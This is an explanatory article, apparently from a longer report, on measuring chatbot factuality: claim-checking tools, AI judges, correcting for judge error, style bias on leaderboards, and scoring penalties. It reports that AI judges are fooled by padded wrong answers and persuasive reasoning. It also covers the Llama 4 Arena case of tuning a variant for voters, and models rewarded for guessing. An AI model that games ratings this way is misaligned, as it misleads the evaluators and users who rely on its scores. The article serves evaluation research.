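Random sampling can miss the few errors that matter most. Huang and colleagues therefore favoured important and risky claims when they chose 40 from each report. This makes good use of an expert's time, but it probably understates a report's overall accuracy. An evaluator can estimate overall accuracy from a random sample and separately check every claim that the answer's main advice depends on.

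### A claim can match its source and still be false

Many tools only check whether the cited source supports a claim. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025), for example, describes an AI judge that scores each claim 1 if its source fully supports it, 0 if the support is partial and −1 if there is none. This catches invented or misread citations, and it takes less work than an open search because the citation identifies the source to check.

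Checking whether a cited source supports a claim can't establish that the claim is true, because the source may be wrong. Suppose a chatbot writes that a museum opens on Mondays and links to the museum's page from 2023. The page supports the claim, but the museum has since changed its hours. A true claim can also fail the check if it links to an irrelevant page, and claims without a citation aren't checked at all.

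*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search tool, tested whether Reddit users' comments supported 2,000 claims from the tool's answers. As the researchers intended, this measures only how faithfully the tool reports its sources. A false claim could pass if several users had repeated the same myth.

An evaluator has to look beyond the sources an answer cites to know whether a claim is true. Huang and colleagues argue that in science this means comparing the claim with the wider literature, because a cited paper may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

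### From biographies to research reports

The current method goes back to FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. It split model-written biographies into short factual claims and measured the share that Wikipedia supported. Biographies suited the method because they contain many plain facts and Wikipedia covers most well-known people.

In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues extended the idea to other subjects with SAFE. Their system splits an answer into facts, rewrites vague references such as "he" or "the company", removes facts that aren't relevant to the question, and searches the web to check the rest. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports that critics found the relevance step also removed many verifiable claims. Those critics built VeriScore, which extracts only verifiable claims and uses the surrounding sentences to interpret each one.

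Later work mostly focused on making checking more efficient. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes two such tools. VeriFastScore uses a small model trained to extract and check all the claims in roughly one pass, and FaStFact skips the search for claims that the checker is confident about. EAVer also uses confidence to decide when to search. It groups claims about the same person or thing and searches if the checker is less than highly confident about any claim in the group. The weakness of skipping searches is that the checker won't look up a claim when it is highly confident but wrong.

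Developers now use claim checking on their own products. For GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI had its o3 model list the factual claims in an answer, then check them in batches of ten with web access and mark each one true, false or unsure. In a separate test on prompts typical of ChatGPT use, OpenAI's AI grader agreed with people on 75% of claims. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader had tended to catch real errors the people had missed.

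OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than the model it replaced in ChatGPT. The company measured this on three sets of difficult prompts, including medical, legal and financial questions and conversations in which users had flagged an error. It warns that the error rates on these prompts don't represent ordinary use.

### How good is DeepResearchEval's checker?

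The accuracy figures for the 900 research reports in DeepResearchEval came from an AI agent built on GPT-5-mini. The agent splits each report into parts, then checks and labels the statements in each part. It gives its evidence and reasoning for every label, so a person can review the decision.

To test the agent, Wang and colleagues had four experts label 80 statements. The agent and the experts agreed on 73%, with wrong and unknown counted as one category. An expert assisted by GPT-5.2 then reviewed 20 disagreements and sided with the agent in 14 of them.

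In one case, a report stated that training the DeepSeek-V3 model took "2,788M" hours of computing on graphics chips. The correct figure was 2.788 million, a thousand times smaller. The agent detected the error, but the human expert had marked the statement correct.

If every label that the agent and the experts agreed on was correct, the agent was right about nine times in ten. But nobody reviewed those labels, so any mistakes the agent and the experts shared would have gone unnoticed. With only 20 disagreements, a 14–6 split could be due to chance. And GPT-5.2 comes from the same company as the agent's model, so the two may make similar mistakes.

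The agent can also be too strict. One report gave a cost of $50,000 to $200,000 for basic AI triage systems, which sort patients by urgency. The agent found a page with the same range, but other pages gave different ones, so it chose "unknown". The reviewer ruled that the claim was right because a source supported it, which is debatable because one web page doesn't establish what such systems usually cost.

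The validation also doesn't show how well the agent separates wrong statements from unknown ones. One published example combines a true claim about Chinese 7-nanometre chips with a claim about mass production at 5 nanometres that the agent couldn't confirm. Under its instructions, the agent should have labelled this example "unknown", but it labelled it "wrong". The share of statements it confirmed is therefore more reliable than its count of errors.

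### Who should check the claims?

Experts make many mistakes when they check claims alone. Huang and colleagues recruited specialists at PhD level to check reports on their own subjects. The researchers hid 143 claims whose correct labels they knew among the others, and they had inserted an error into 120 of these. The specialists labelled only 60.8% of the 143 correctly. Even if they wrongly rejected every sound claim, they must have missed at least 33 of the inserted errors.

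The specialists did much better when they could review an AI agent's work. Whenever an agent's verdict differed from the current label, the specialists compared the agent's evidence with the existing reasoning for the label and decided which was stronger. After three rounds with increasingly capable agents, 90.9% of the labels were correct.

The specialists didn't just defer to the AI. In the round with the weakest agent, they accepted its corrections on 32 of the 40 claims that they had got wrong and it had got right. It misled them on only 4 of the 23 claims where it was wrong and they had been right. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the same claims again.

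The three rounds of review also took only 34.5% of the specialists' total working time, and their first attempt took the rest. An evaluator could therefore have an AI system check every sampled claim, ask a specialist to label some of them independently, and then have the specialist settle the disagreements. The specialist should label the claims before seeing the AI system's verdicts, as in this study, because people may defer more if they see the verdicts first.

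Whoever checks an answer's accuracy shouldn't see its ratings. A checker who knows that an answer scored nine out of ten may accept weak evidence for its claims or stop searching too soon, which would inflate the accuracy figure too. In CompareDR, the AI checker isn't allowed to assign a score, and a separate step decides whether its evidence should change the rating. To measure the gap between rating and accuracy, an evaluator should also keep the original rating, given before anyone saw the evidence.

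Hiding the chatbot's name is just as important, since the physicians in the study by Shekar and colleagues marked answers down when they knew AI had written them. In *Dr. Google to Dr. ChatGPT*, which tested four early chatbots on appendicitis, three investigators scored the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. Giving the checker a plain list of claims also hides the answer's headings and confident tone. If a claim is unclear, the checker can look up the sentence it came from.

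### Correcting for the checker's mistakes

Suppose a checker marks 70% of a chatbot's claims right. Tests on claims with known labels show that it recognises 90% of right claims and catches 80% of wrong ones. Its 70% includes some wrong claims that it missed and leaves out some right ones that it rejected. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

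corrected share = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Here *p* is the share of all claims the checker marks as right, *q*₁ is the share of right claims it marks as right, and *q*₀ is the share of wrong claims it marks as wrong. In this example, the corrected share of right claims is (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.70, or about 71%.

Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 claims, of which 714 are right. The checker accepts about 643 of those and wrongly accepts about 57 of the other 286, so it marks 700 claims right in total. Its two kinds of mistake almost cancel out here, but they won't for every chatbot. If the same checker marks 50% of another chatbot's claims right, the corrected share is 43%. The gap between the two chatbots is then about 29 points, compared with 20 before the correction.

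A poor checker can be very inaccurate. Huang and colleagues compared several checkers on 621 claims from research reports, counting inconclusive claims as unsupported. Each checker's published accuracy, precision and recall are enough to estimate the share of claims it accepted. The correct share was about 61%.

| Checker | Supported claims recognised | Unsupported claims caught | Share of all claims accepted |
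|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 41% | 80% | 33% |
| GPT-Researcher | 99% | 22% | 91% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 88% | 77% | 63% |

SAFE judges claims from the previews in search results and often rejects a claim when it finds nothing. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent used here as a checker, tends to accept a claim when it finds pages on the same topic. DeepFact-Eval, which Huang and colleagues built, reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions about the details. It did best, but the experts had reviewed its verdicts while setting the correct labels, which may have favoured it. DeepFact-Eval cost about $1.16 per claim, or $0.21 when it checked claims in groups of ten, but grouping lowered its accuracy from 83.4% to 76.3%.

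The formula could in theory correct all three, but for SAFE and GPT-Researcher the denominator is only about 0.21, so a one-point error in the observed share would change the result by almost five points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable in such cases. The correction can also fail completely. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge reported no defects in a batch of work by AI agents that handle transactions, while human reviewers confirmed 23, a number no formula could have recovered from the judge's report.

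The correction also assumes that the checker is equally good on every chatbot's claims, which may not be true if some chatbots' errors are more plausible than others'. Suppose the checker catches only 60% of a persuasive chatbot's wrong claims. If it marks 70% of that chatbot's claims as right, the corrected share is (0.70 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.60 − 1), or 60%, instead of 71%. Testing the checker on some claims from each chatbot is therefore safer.

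### Comparing ratings with accuracy

A rating out of ten and a percentage of correct claims are on different scales, so the difference between them means little. An evaluator can instead rank the chatbots on each measure and look for the largest differences between the two ranks. Here is an invented example with 200 checked claims per chatbot.

| Chatbot | Average rating | Rank by rating | Accuracy | Rank by accuracy |
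|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8.6 | 1 | 72% | 4 |
| Q | 8.1 | 2 | 88% | 1 |
| R | 7.7 | 3 | 85% | 2 |
| S | 7.2 | 4 | 74% | 3 |
| T | 6.4 | 5 | 70% | 5 |

P drops from first place on ratings to fourth on accuracy. Its accuracy has a margin of error of about six points, so it may be as accurate as S or T, but it is clearly less accurate than Q and R. In DeepResearchEval, Manus showed the largest difference between the two measures, but it did better on accuracy than on ratings.

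The evaluator should then read the answers whose ratings and accuracy differ most, starting with those that have high ratings and low accuracy. Some may have won because the rubric gave accuracy too little weight, others because the rater missed the errors or liked being agreed with. The checker may also have been wrong. Its worst mistakes tend to show up among the largest differences, so someone should recheck the claims in those answers before blaming the rater.

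It helps to report more than one measure of accuracy. If 95% of a chatbot's claims are right and its errors are spread at random, 64% of its answers with 20 claims will contain at least one error. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 release, shows three measures.

| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
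|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

GPT-5 main made fewer errors than GPT-4o, but it also gave fewer correct claims per answer.

Accuracy and overall ratings sometimes agree. *Performance evaluation of large language models in bladder cancer patient education Q&A* ranks five chatbots in the same order for both, with ChatGPT first and Gemini last. However, it defines accuracy as agreement with medical guidelines, and none of the answers directly contradicted them. The lowest-scoring chatbots left out more key information, which could lower both scores.

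### An expert audit of health answers

In a study published in the medical journal *BMJ Open* in April 2026, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and had two experts rate the answers. The experts found 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026).

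The experts used criteria set in advance. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* explains that an answer was problematic if it could plausibly lead someone without medical training towards ineffective treatment, or to harm if they followed it without professional guidance. The experts also looked for false balance, in which an answer presents scientific and unscientific claims as equally credible. An answer can mislead by what it leaves out or how it presents the evidence, so the 49.6% is not an error rate for single claims.

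The chatbots consistently sounded confident, gave few caveats, and refused to answer only twice. People and AI judges tend to overrate answers like these, but the audit didn't collect ratings from ordinary users. Having such users rate the same 250 answers would show whether they scored the problematic ones any lower. About four in five of the highly problematic answers came from open-ended questions, which have no single right answer to compare with.

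The figures probably overstate how often people get bad advice from chatbots today. Tiller and colleagues tested the chatbots in February 2025, using questions written to push them towards misinformation. A smaller test of newer chatbots, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, covered a type of wrist injury. Eight of the 44 answers contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, four from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reviewers found none in the answers from ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity, and nothing potentially harmful in any of the 44.

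## How can an evaluator tell whether style is deciding the result?

Claim checking can show that a highly rated chatbot makes more errors than its rivals, but not why raters preferred it. They may have liked its style, or it may have given more useful advice despite the errors. One way to find out is to have people rate versions of the same answer that differ in only one respect, such as length or a planted error (a mistake added deliberately to see whether the rating falls). If people have already voted, the evaluator can use statistics to estimate how much style contributed to the result.

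### A right answer against a padded wrong one

In October 2026, Li, Liu and colleagues ran a large experiment of this kind, described in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*. They took 2,092 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics and paired each correct answer with a flawed one written by GPT-4o. Each flawed answer contained one of four kinds of error: an invented fact, a reversed logical relationship (such as swapping cause and effect), a qualified claim turned into an absolute one, or the omission of an essential condition, such as which patients shouldn't take a drug.

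Seven AI judges then picked the better answer in three versions of each pair. In the plain version, the answers stayed as they were. In the polished version, both answers had a more formal, authoritative tone but about the same length. In the padded version, the flawed answer was about twice as long and the correct one was unchanged.

| Judge | Verdict changed after polishing both answers | Verdict changed after padding the wrong answer | Right in both the plain and padded versions |
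|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9.4% | 41.4% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o | 4.5% | 33.3% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.9% | 34.0% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.6% | 15.9% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0% | 12.9% | 85.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.7% | 12.2% | 85.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 5.9% | 92.9% |

GPT-4o picked the correct answer in about 92% of the unpadded pairs, so nearly all of the choices it changed after padding went from right to wrong. Padding hardly affected Claude Sonnet 4.5. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and padding may affect newer ones less.

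The table's comparison of polish with padding isn't fair, because both answers were polished but only the wrong one was padded. Polish looks almost harmless there, but to find out whether it can make a wrong answer win, an evaluator has to compare a polished wrong answer with a plain correct one.

The judges also saw every pair in both orders. GPT-4o mini gave the same verdict both times in 80.9% of cases. It was right both times in 61.0% of cases and wrong both times in 19.9%, so a judge's consistency doesn't show that it is correct.

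A judge can also pick the right answer for the wrong reason. Li and colleagues used another model to check whether 700 explanations of correct verdicts identified the planted error, and it counted 89% as doing so. The true share is probably a little higher, because the model sometimes rejected explanations that a person accepted.

### Missing conditions and the choice of errors

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the strongest judge overall but the weakest at noticing omissions. In the plain pairs, it chose correctly 86% of the time when the flawed answer left out an essential condition, compared with 97% to 99% for the other three kinds of error. GPT-4o mini, the weakest judge overall, chose correctly in 95% of these omission cases.

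The judges had more trouble with omissions in a harder set of 139 pairs, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had added a minor flaw to the correct answer and one or two true statements to the wrong one. Five of the seven judges chose correctly in only 33% to 38% of the 30 omission cases, when guessing would give 50%. With so few cases, the figures are rough. But the result makes sense, since the extra statements could make an incomplete answer look more thorough than the complete one.

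Results also depend on the source of the errors. For 200 of the questions, Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new flawed answers. The judges' accuracy on invented facts fell by 22 to 40 percentage points, even though GPT-4o had rated the new errors about as subtle as the old ones. The judges' ranking on invented facts did not change. A test like this can therefore show which judge is better at catching invented facts, but not how many errors a judge will miss in ordinary use.

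Planted errors can test people as well. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowdworkers, experts and language models to rate deliberately flawed answers, and reported a bias in the ratings of answers with factual errors.

### When the judge sees the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A judge that reads the reasoning has more evidence, but also more fluent text that might persuade it. Tu, Ni and Bi tested this with short factual questions in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (April 2026). A small model, Qwen3-8B, answered 500 of the questions and got 23% right. Judges marked each answer right or wrong twice, once seeing only the answer and once seeing the reasoning too.

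The percentages below come from the published counts. Each cell has the figure for the answer alone, then the figure for the answer with its reasoning.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 58% → 74% | 6% → 6% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

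The weaker judges accepted many more wrong answers after reading the reasoning. Claude rejected most of the wrong answers but also 44% of the right ones, perhaps because a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning, every judge, including the stronger ones, accepted more answers after reading the reasoning.

Tu and colleagues also inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into the reasoning, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, without changing the answers to the questions. GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of the answers with the original reasoning, 18.4% with the irrelevant sentences at the start, and 39.2% with them at the end. Making all four sentences false made little difference, with GPT-4o accepting 23.4% when they came first. The break in the flow seems to have affected this judge more than whether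 the sentences were true.

Rambling reasoning can be a sign of a confused model, so it was reasonable for the judges to lose some trust. They also had to give their verdicts immediately, and might have done better if they had reasoned first.

### A scoring system that mostly ignored padding

Style doesn't sway every automated scoring system. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (March 2026), Walsh and Ivan tested a system that scores students' short written answers about situations at work or college, such as a dispute between the leaders of a group project. The system is meant to reward skills such as collaboration and ignore the quality of the writing. A language model checks each answer for signs of the skill, and a simple statistical formula, fitted to human ratings, converts them into a score from 1 to 5.

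Walsh and Ivan altered 545 answers and scored them again. The original average was 3.11.

| Change to the answer | New average |
|---|---|
| Repeat the whole answer | 2.82 |
| Add a restatement of the situation (77% longer) | 3.12 |
| Add a stock phrase about being respectful and non-judgmental | 3.28 |
| Rewrite at a much lower reading level | 2.89 |
| Rewrite at a higher reading level | 3.22 |
| Corrupt 30% of the characters | 2.98 |
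| Attach the answer to a question about a different skill | 1.69 |

Repeating the answer lowered the score, whereas in an older scoring system that Walsh and Ivan cite, repetition had raised it by almost a point on a six-point scale. The stock phrase raised it slightly, perhaps because the phrase is relevant. The system's design may explain its resistance to padding, since the language model checks for specific behaviours rather than giving an overall impression.

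The evidence has limits for anyone who judges chatbots, because Walsh and Ivan work for the company that runs the assessment and tested only one system. They also didn't plant false claims, so a system that ignores padding and spelling might still miss a factual error.

### A small test plan

An evaluator can build a useful test from 200 questions with known answers. For each question, the evaluator writes a correct answer and a copy with one planted error, then prepares plain, polished and padded versions of both, which makes six versions per question. If the test covers four kinds of error, each kind gets 50 questions.

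The errors should range from obvious to subtle. An obvious error might contradict something in the question, a moderate one might be clear to anyone who knows the subject, and a subtle one might be noticed only by a specialist who looks it up. The evaluator should test these grades on a few people first, because in the experiment by Li and colleagues, GPT-4o's subtlety ratings only weakly predicted which errors the judges missed. Someone should also check that polishing or padding an answer didn't correct its error or add new claims.

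The rater then scores every version separately. Here are some invented averages out of ten.

| | Plain | Polished | Padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 8.0 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Answer with a planted error | 6.2 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| Drop caused by the error | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The drop in the last row shows whether the error lowers the rating. If polish had added 0.4 points to both answers, the drop would still be 1.8, and the evaluator could subtract the 0.4 as a fixed bonus. In this table, polish hides the error because it adds 0.4 points to the correct answer but 1.7 to the wrong one, so the polished wrong answer scores almost as much as the plain correct one.

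How large the drop should be depends on the error, so the evaluator should decide this before seeing any scores. At a minimum, an error that would change the reader's decision should cost more than polish or padding can add. The drop also has to be larger than chance would produce. If the difference between the two scores for a question typically varies by about two points, the 95% margin of error for 200 questions is:

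1.96 × 2 / √200 ≈ 0.28

A drop of 0.5 is therefore real but small. With 50 questions, the margin of error would be 0.55, and the evaluator couldn't tell a drop of 0.5 from no drop. Walsh and Ivan needed at least 500 answers because they wanted to measure very small effects.

In pairwise comparisons, the evaluator should show the rater the plain correct answer with the plain wrong one, then with the polished wrong one, using both orders for each pair. A verdict counts as right only if the rater picks the correct answer in both orders. Suppose that, out of 200 verdicts, polishing the wrong answer turns 30 from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. The net loss is 20 right verdicts, or 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about six points, so the polish very likely caused it.

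An AI judge can score all 1,200 versions because it starts each request with no memory of the others. A person who sees two versions of the same answer may notice what changed, so each human rater should get only one version, or one pair of versions, per question.

### Removing style from votes

On a public leaderboard, nobody can go back and rewrite the answers that people voted on. Style control estimates from the existing votes which model would win if length and formatting were equal. It extends the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength based on its wins and losses:

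P(A beats B) = σ(θA − θB + β·(xA − xB))

P(A beats B) is the probability that a voter prefers model A's answer. θA and θB are the strengths of the two models, apart from style. xA and xB are lists of style measurements for the two answers, such as length and number of headings, and β is a list with a weight for each measurement. The dot means that we multiply each difference in style by its weight and add up the results. The function σ turns the total into a probability:

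σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The total inside the brackets is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to its chance of losing. A total of 0 means A has a 50% chance of winning, and a positive total means A is more likely to win than lose.

In an invented example, A beats B in 60% of votes, so the log-odds are ln(0.60/0.40) ≈ 0.41. A's answers have 600 words and B's have 200. The difference can be measured as a fraction of the combined length, (600 − 200)/800 = 0.5. If the weight on length is 1.0, length accounts for 0.50 of the log-odds. Subtracting that leaves 0.41 − 0.50 = −0.09, which is a win rate of about 48% for A and puts B slightly ahead.

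The weight on length comes from variation between votes. The calculation finds the strengths and weights that make the actual votes most likely. If A wins more often when its answer is unusually long for A, and the same is true of other models, the calculation attributes part of A's success to length. If A's answers were always three times as long as B's and there were no other models, an evaluator couldn't tell from the votes whether A won because of length or strength.

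### How the rankings changed

LMSYS, which then ran the Chatbot Arena website, introduced style control there in *Does style matter?* (2024). It controlled for length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For each feature, it divided the difference between the two answers by their combined total, as in the example, because 20 extra words matter more in a 20-word answer than in a 500-word one.

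Length had by far the strongest influence, with a weight of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. One extra unit of length, on LMSYS's rescaled measure, would raise a 50% chance of winning to about 56%. When LMSYS left length out, the weights on formatting were roughly two to four times as large, presumably because long answers tend to have more formatting.

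| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Four of these models had tied for 6th place, but with style control they ranged from 4th to 18th. Claude 3 Opus came 14th, 8th or 10th depending on which features LMSYS controlled for, so there is no single "style-free" ranking.

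An earlier method, length-controlled AlpacaEval, applied the same idea to AI judges. Each further increase in length counts for less. In the formula LMSYS gives, a length difference of three standard deviations (a measure of typical spread) counts only about 1.3 times as much as a difference of one.

### The Llama 4 dispute

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised a high score, 1417, on LMArena's Chatbot Arena leaderboard. The score belonged to a different version from the one people could download. Meta's launch announcement attributed it to "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, and LMArena later said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (both quoted in Willison, 2025).

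LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so people could see what voters saw. According to The Decoder (2025), the experimental version consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers and often used emoticons. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

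Meta said it was experimenting with many versions and this one was optimised for chat. Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model "experimental". The main problem was that readers could easily mistake the score for that of the model they could download.

The gap in rank doesn't show how much of the experimental version's success was due to style, because the two versions may have differed in other ways. A later analysis by Arena, as the company now calls itself, gives a better idea by adding the number of emojis and the tone of each answer to the style features. With those added, the experimental Llama 4 and Grok-3 fell in the ranking while Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. The original version of style control counted neither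 emojis nor tone, so it would have credited their effect to the model's strength.

### How the leaderboard works now

According to its *FAQ*, Arena still ranks models with Bradley–Terry and adds terms to control for style. It counts only votes that people cast before they see the models' names.

In May 2026 Arena added terms for two other biases. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* explains that since March 2026, 10% of ordinary one-to-one chats have turned into comparisons between two models. In these votes, people favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been chatting with. But in August 2025 Arena had switched the search leaderboard to ordinary Bradley–Terry, without style terms, because style affected search votes differently.

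The rules for developers are stricter too. Under Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a developer that wants a public score before release must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Developers may still test several unreleased variants privately and choose which to release. This favours variants that happened to draw favourable voters, so Arena marks the chosen variant's score as preliminary until it receives enough new votes after release.

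A change of rank may also be too small to mean anything. Arena therefore publishes a rank spread, the range of places a model could hold given the uncertainty in the scores. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the company's open-source ranking code, includes an example without style control in which the experimental Llama 4 Maverick comes ninth. Its score is 1067, with a plausible range of 1059 to 1075. Only three models have ranges entirely above 1075, so it could be as high as fourth. All the other models in the top ten have ranges that reach above 1059, so it could also be tenth or lower. An evaluator who applies style control should check whether a model's new place is outside its old spread before saying that style decided the result.

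### What style control leaves in and takes out

Style control doesn't measure accuracy. If two models write answers of the same length and format, the formula makes no adjustment between them, even if one invents its facts. θ includes everything else that voters reward, such as a convincing tone or agreement with the user, so a higher θ doesn't mean that a model is right more often. Counting headings can't detect sycophancy, so an evaluator needs a separate test, such as changing the user's stated opinion and checking whether the answer changes with it.

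The method can correct only for style features that someone has measured. A developer whose model loses its advantage from headings and lists could train it to sound more confident or to add irrelevant citations, and the extra wins would count as evidence of a stronger model until someone added those features too.

The basic formula also applies one weight for length to every kind of vote, although length mattered less for simple factual look-ups in Search Arena. It gives a long answer the same bonus whether it is right or wrong. If polish hides errors, as in the invented test scores, there is no fixed bonus to subtract.

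Style control can also take away credit that a model deserves. A set of instructions with all six steps is longer than one with three, and voters may prefer it because it works. LMSYS acknowledges this problem, noting that a written explanation can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. Tone can also be useful. In Arena's data, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them.

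An experiment can help separate useful length from padding. In the example where A won 60% of votes, the estimated effect of length was 0.50 in log-odds. Suppose the evaluator takes correct 200-word answers, pads them to 600 words without adding information, and finds that people choose the padded version 56% of the time. The effect of padding alone is then ln(0.56/0.44) ≈ 0.24, about half of the original estimate. Subtracting 0.24 instead of 0.50 leaves A ahead, with a win rate of about 54%. The rest of the estimated length effect may have come from useful content, but the evaluator would have to check the extra claims to find out whether they were true.

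## How should accuracy count in the final score?

After checking an answer's claims, an evaluator still has to decide how much accuracy should count toward the final score. The simplest option is to give accuracy more weight. The evaluator can also deduct points for wrong claims, set a minimum accuracy an answer must reach before its other qualities count, or report accuracy separately and leave it out of the score.

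The table applies each design to the two explanations of the bridge collapse. With the other weights kept in proportion, A averages 8.6 for fluency, depth and originality, and B averages 5.9. The middle column uses the original accuracy scores, 4 for A and 9 for B. The last column shows the result if A's fluency leads the rater to give it an 8 for accuracy.

| Design | Rater catches A's errors | Rater misses most of them |
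|---|---|---|
| Accuracy carries half the weight | B wins, 7.4 to 6.3 | A wins, 8.3 to 7.4 |
| One point off for every 10% of claims that are wrong | B wins, 4.9 to 2.6 | A wins, 6.6 to 4.9 |
| Accuracy must be at least 7 | B wins because A is disqualified | A wins, 8.6 to 5.9 |
| Separate scores | A has 8.6 and 4, B has 5.9 and 9 | A has 8.6 and 8, B has 5.9 and 9 |

None of the designs helps B much if nobody notices A's errors.

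### A larger weight

A leads by 2.75 points on the other criteria (8.625 − 5.875), and B leads by 5 points on accuracy. If accuracy has a weight of *w*, the other criteria share the remaining 1 − *w*, so B wins when:

5*w* > 2.75(1 − *w*), or *w* > 2.75/7.75 ≈ 35%

The weight B needs rises quickly as the rater becomes more generous to A.

| A's accuracy score | Weight on accuracy that B needs to win |
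|---|---|
| 4 | More than 35% |
| 6 | More than 48% |
| 8 | More than 73% |
| 9 | No weight is enough |

Giving accuracy a larger weight multiplies the difference the rater recorded, so it can't replace checking. It can also have less effect than the weight suggests. If a rater gives every answer a 7 or an 8 for accuracy, those scores can move the total by only half a point at a weight of 50%, while depth scores that range from 3 to 9 can move it by 1.8 points at a weight of 30%.

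The main advantage of weights is that they are easy to change. If the evaluator publishes the score for each criterion, readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own.

### Points off for wrong answers

Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this teaches models to guess. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday at random has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, but no chance if it admits ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses an AI judge with a ten-point rubric, and "I don't know" may still score lower there than a passable answer with made-up facts.

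Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold, *t*, and set the penalty to match. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold.

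| Threshold (*t*) | Penalty | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, which is a slip.)

Some school and university entrance exams have long penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, as exam instructions do, so that the model can adjust. They tested this in an updated version of the paper, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Four leading models from late 2025 answered 4,326 factual questions. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and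 Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

But the models didn't adjust enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time.

The researchers also tried a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers conflict. The safeguard reduced errors in all four models but lowered their scores on the usual accuracy measure, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would have a reason to leave it out. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty for errors, including zero. At zero, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

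### Applying the penalty to a long answer

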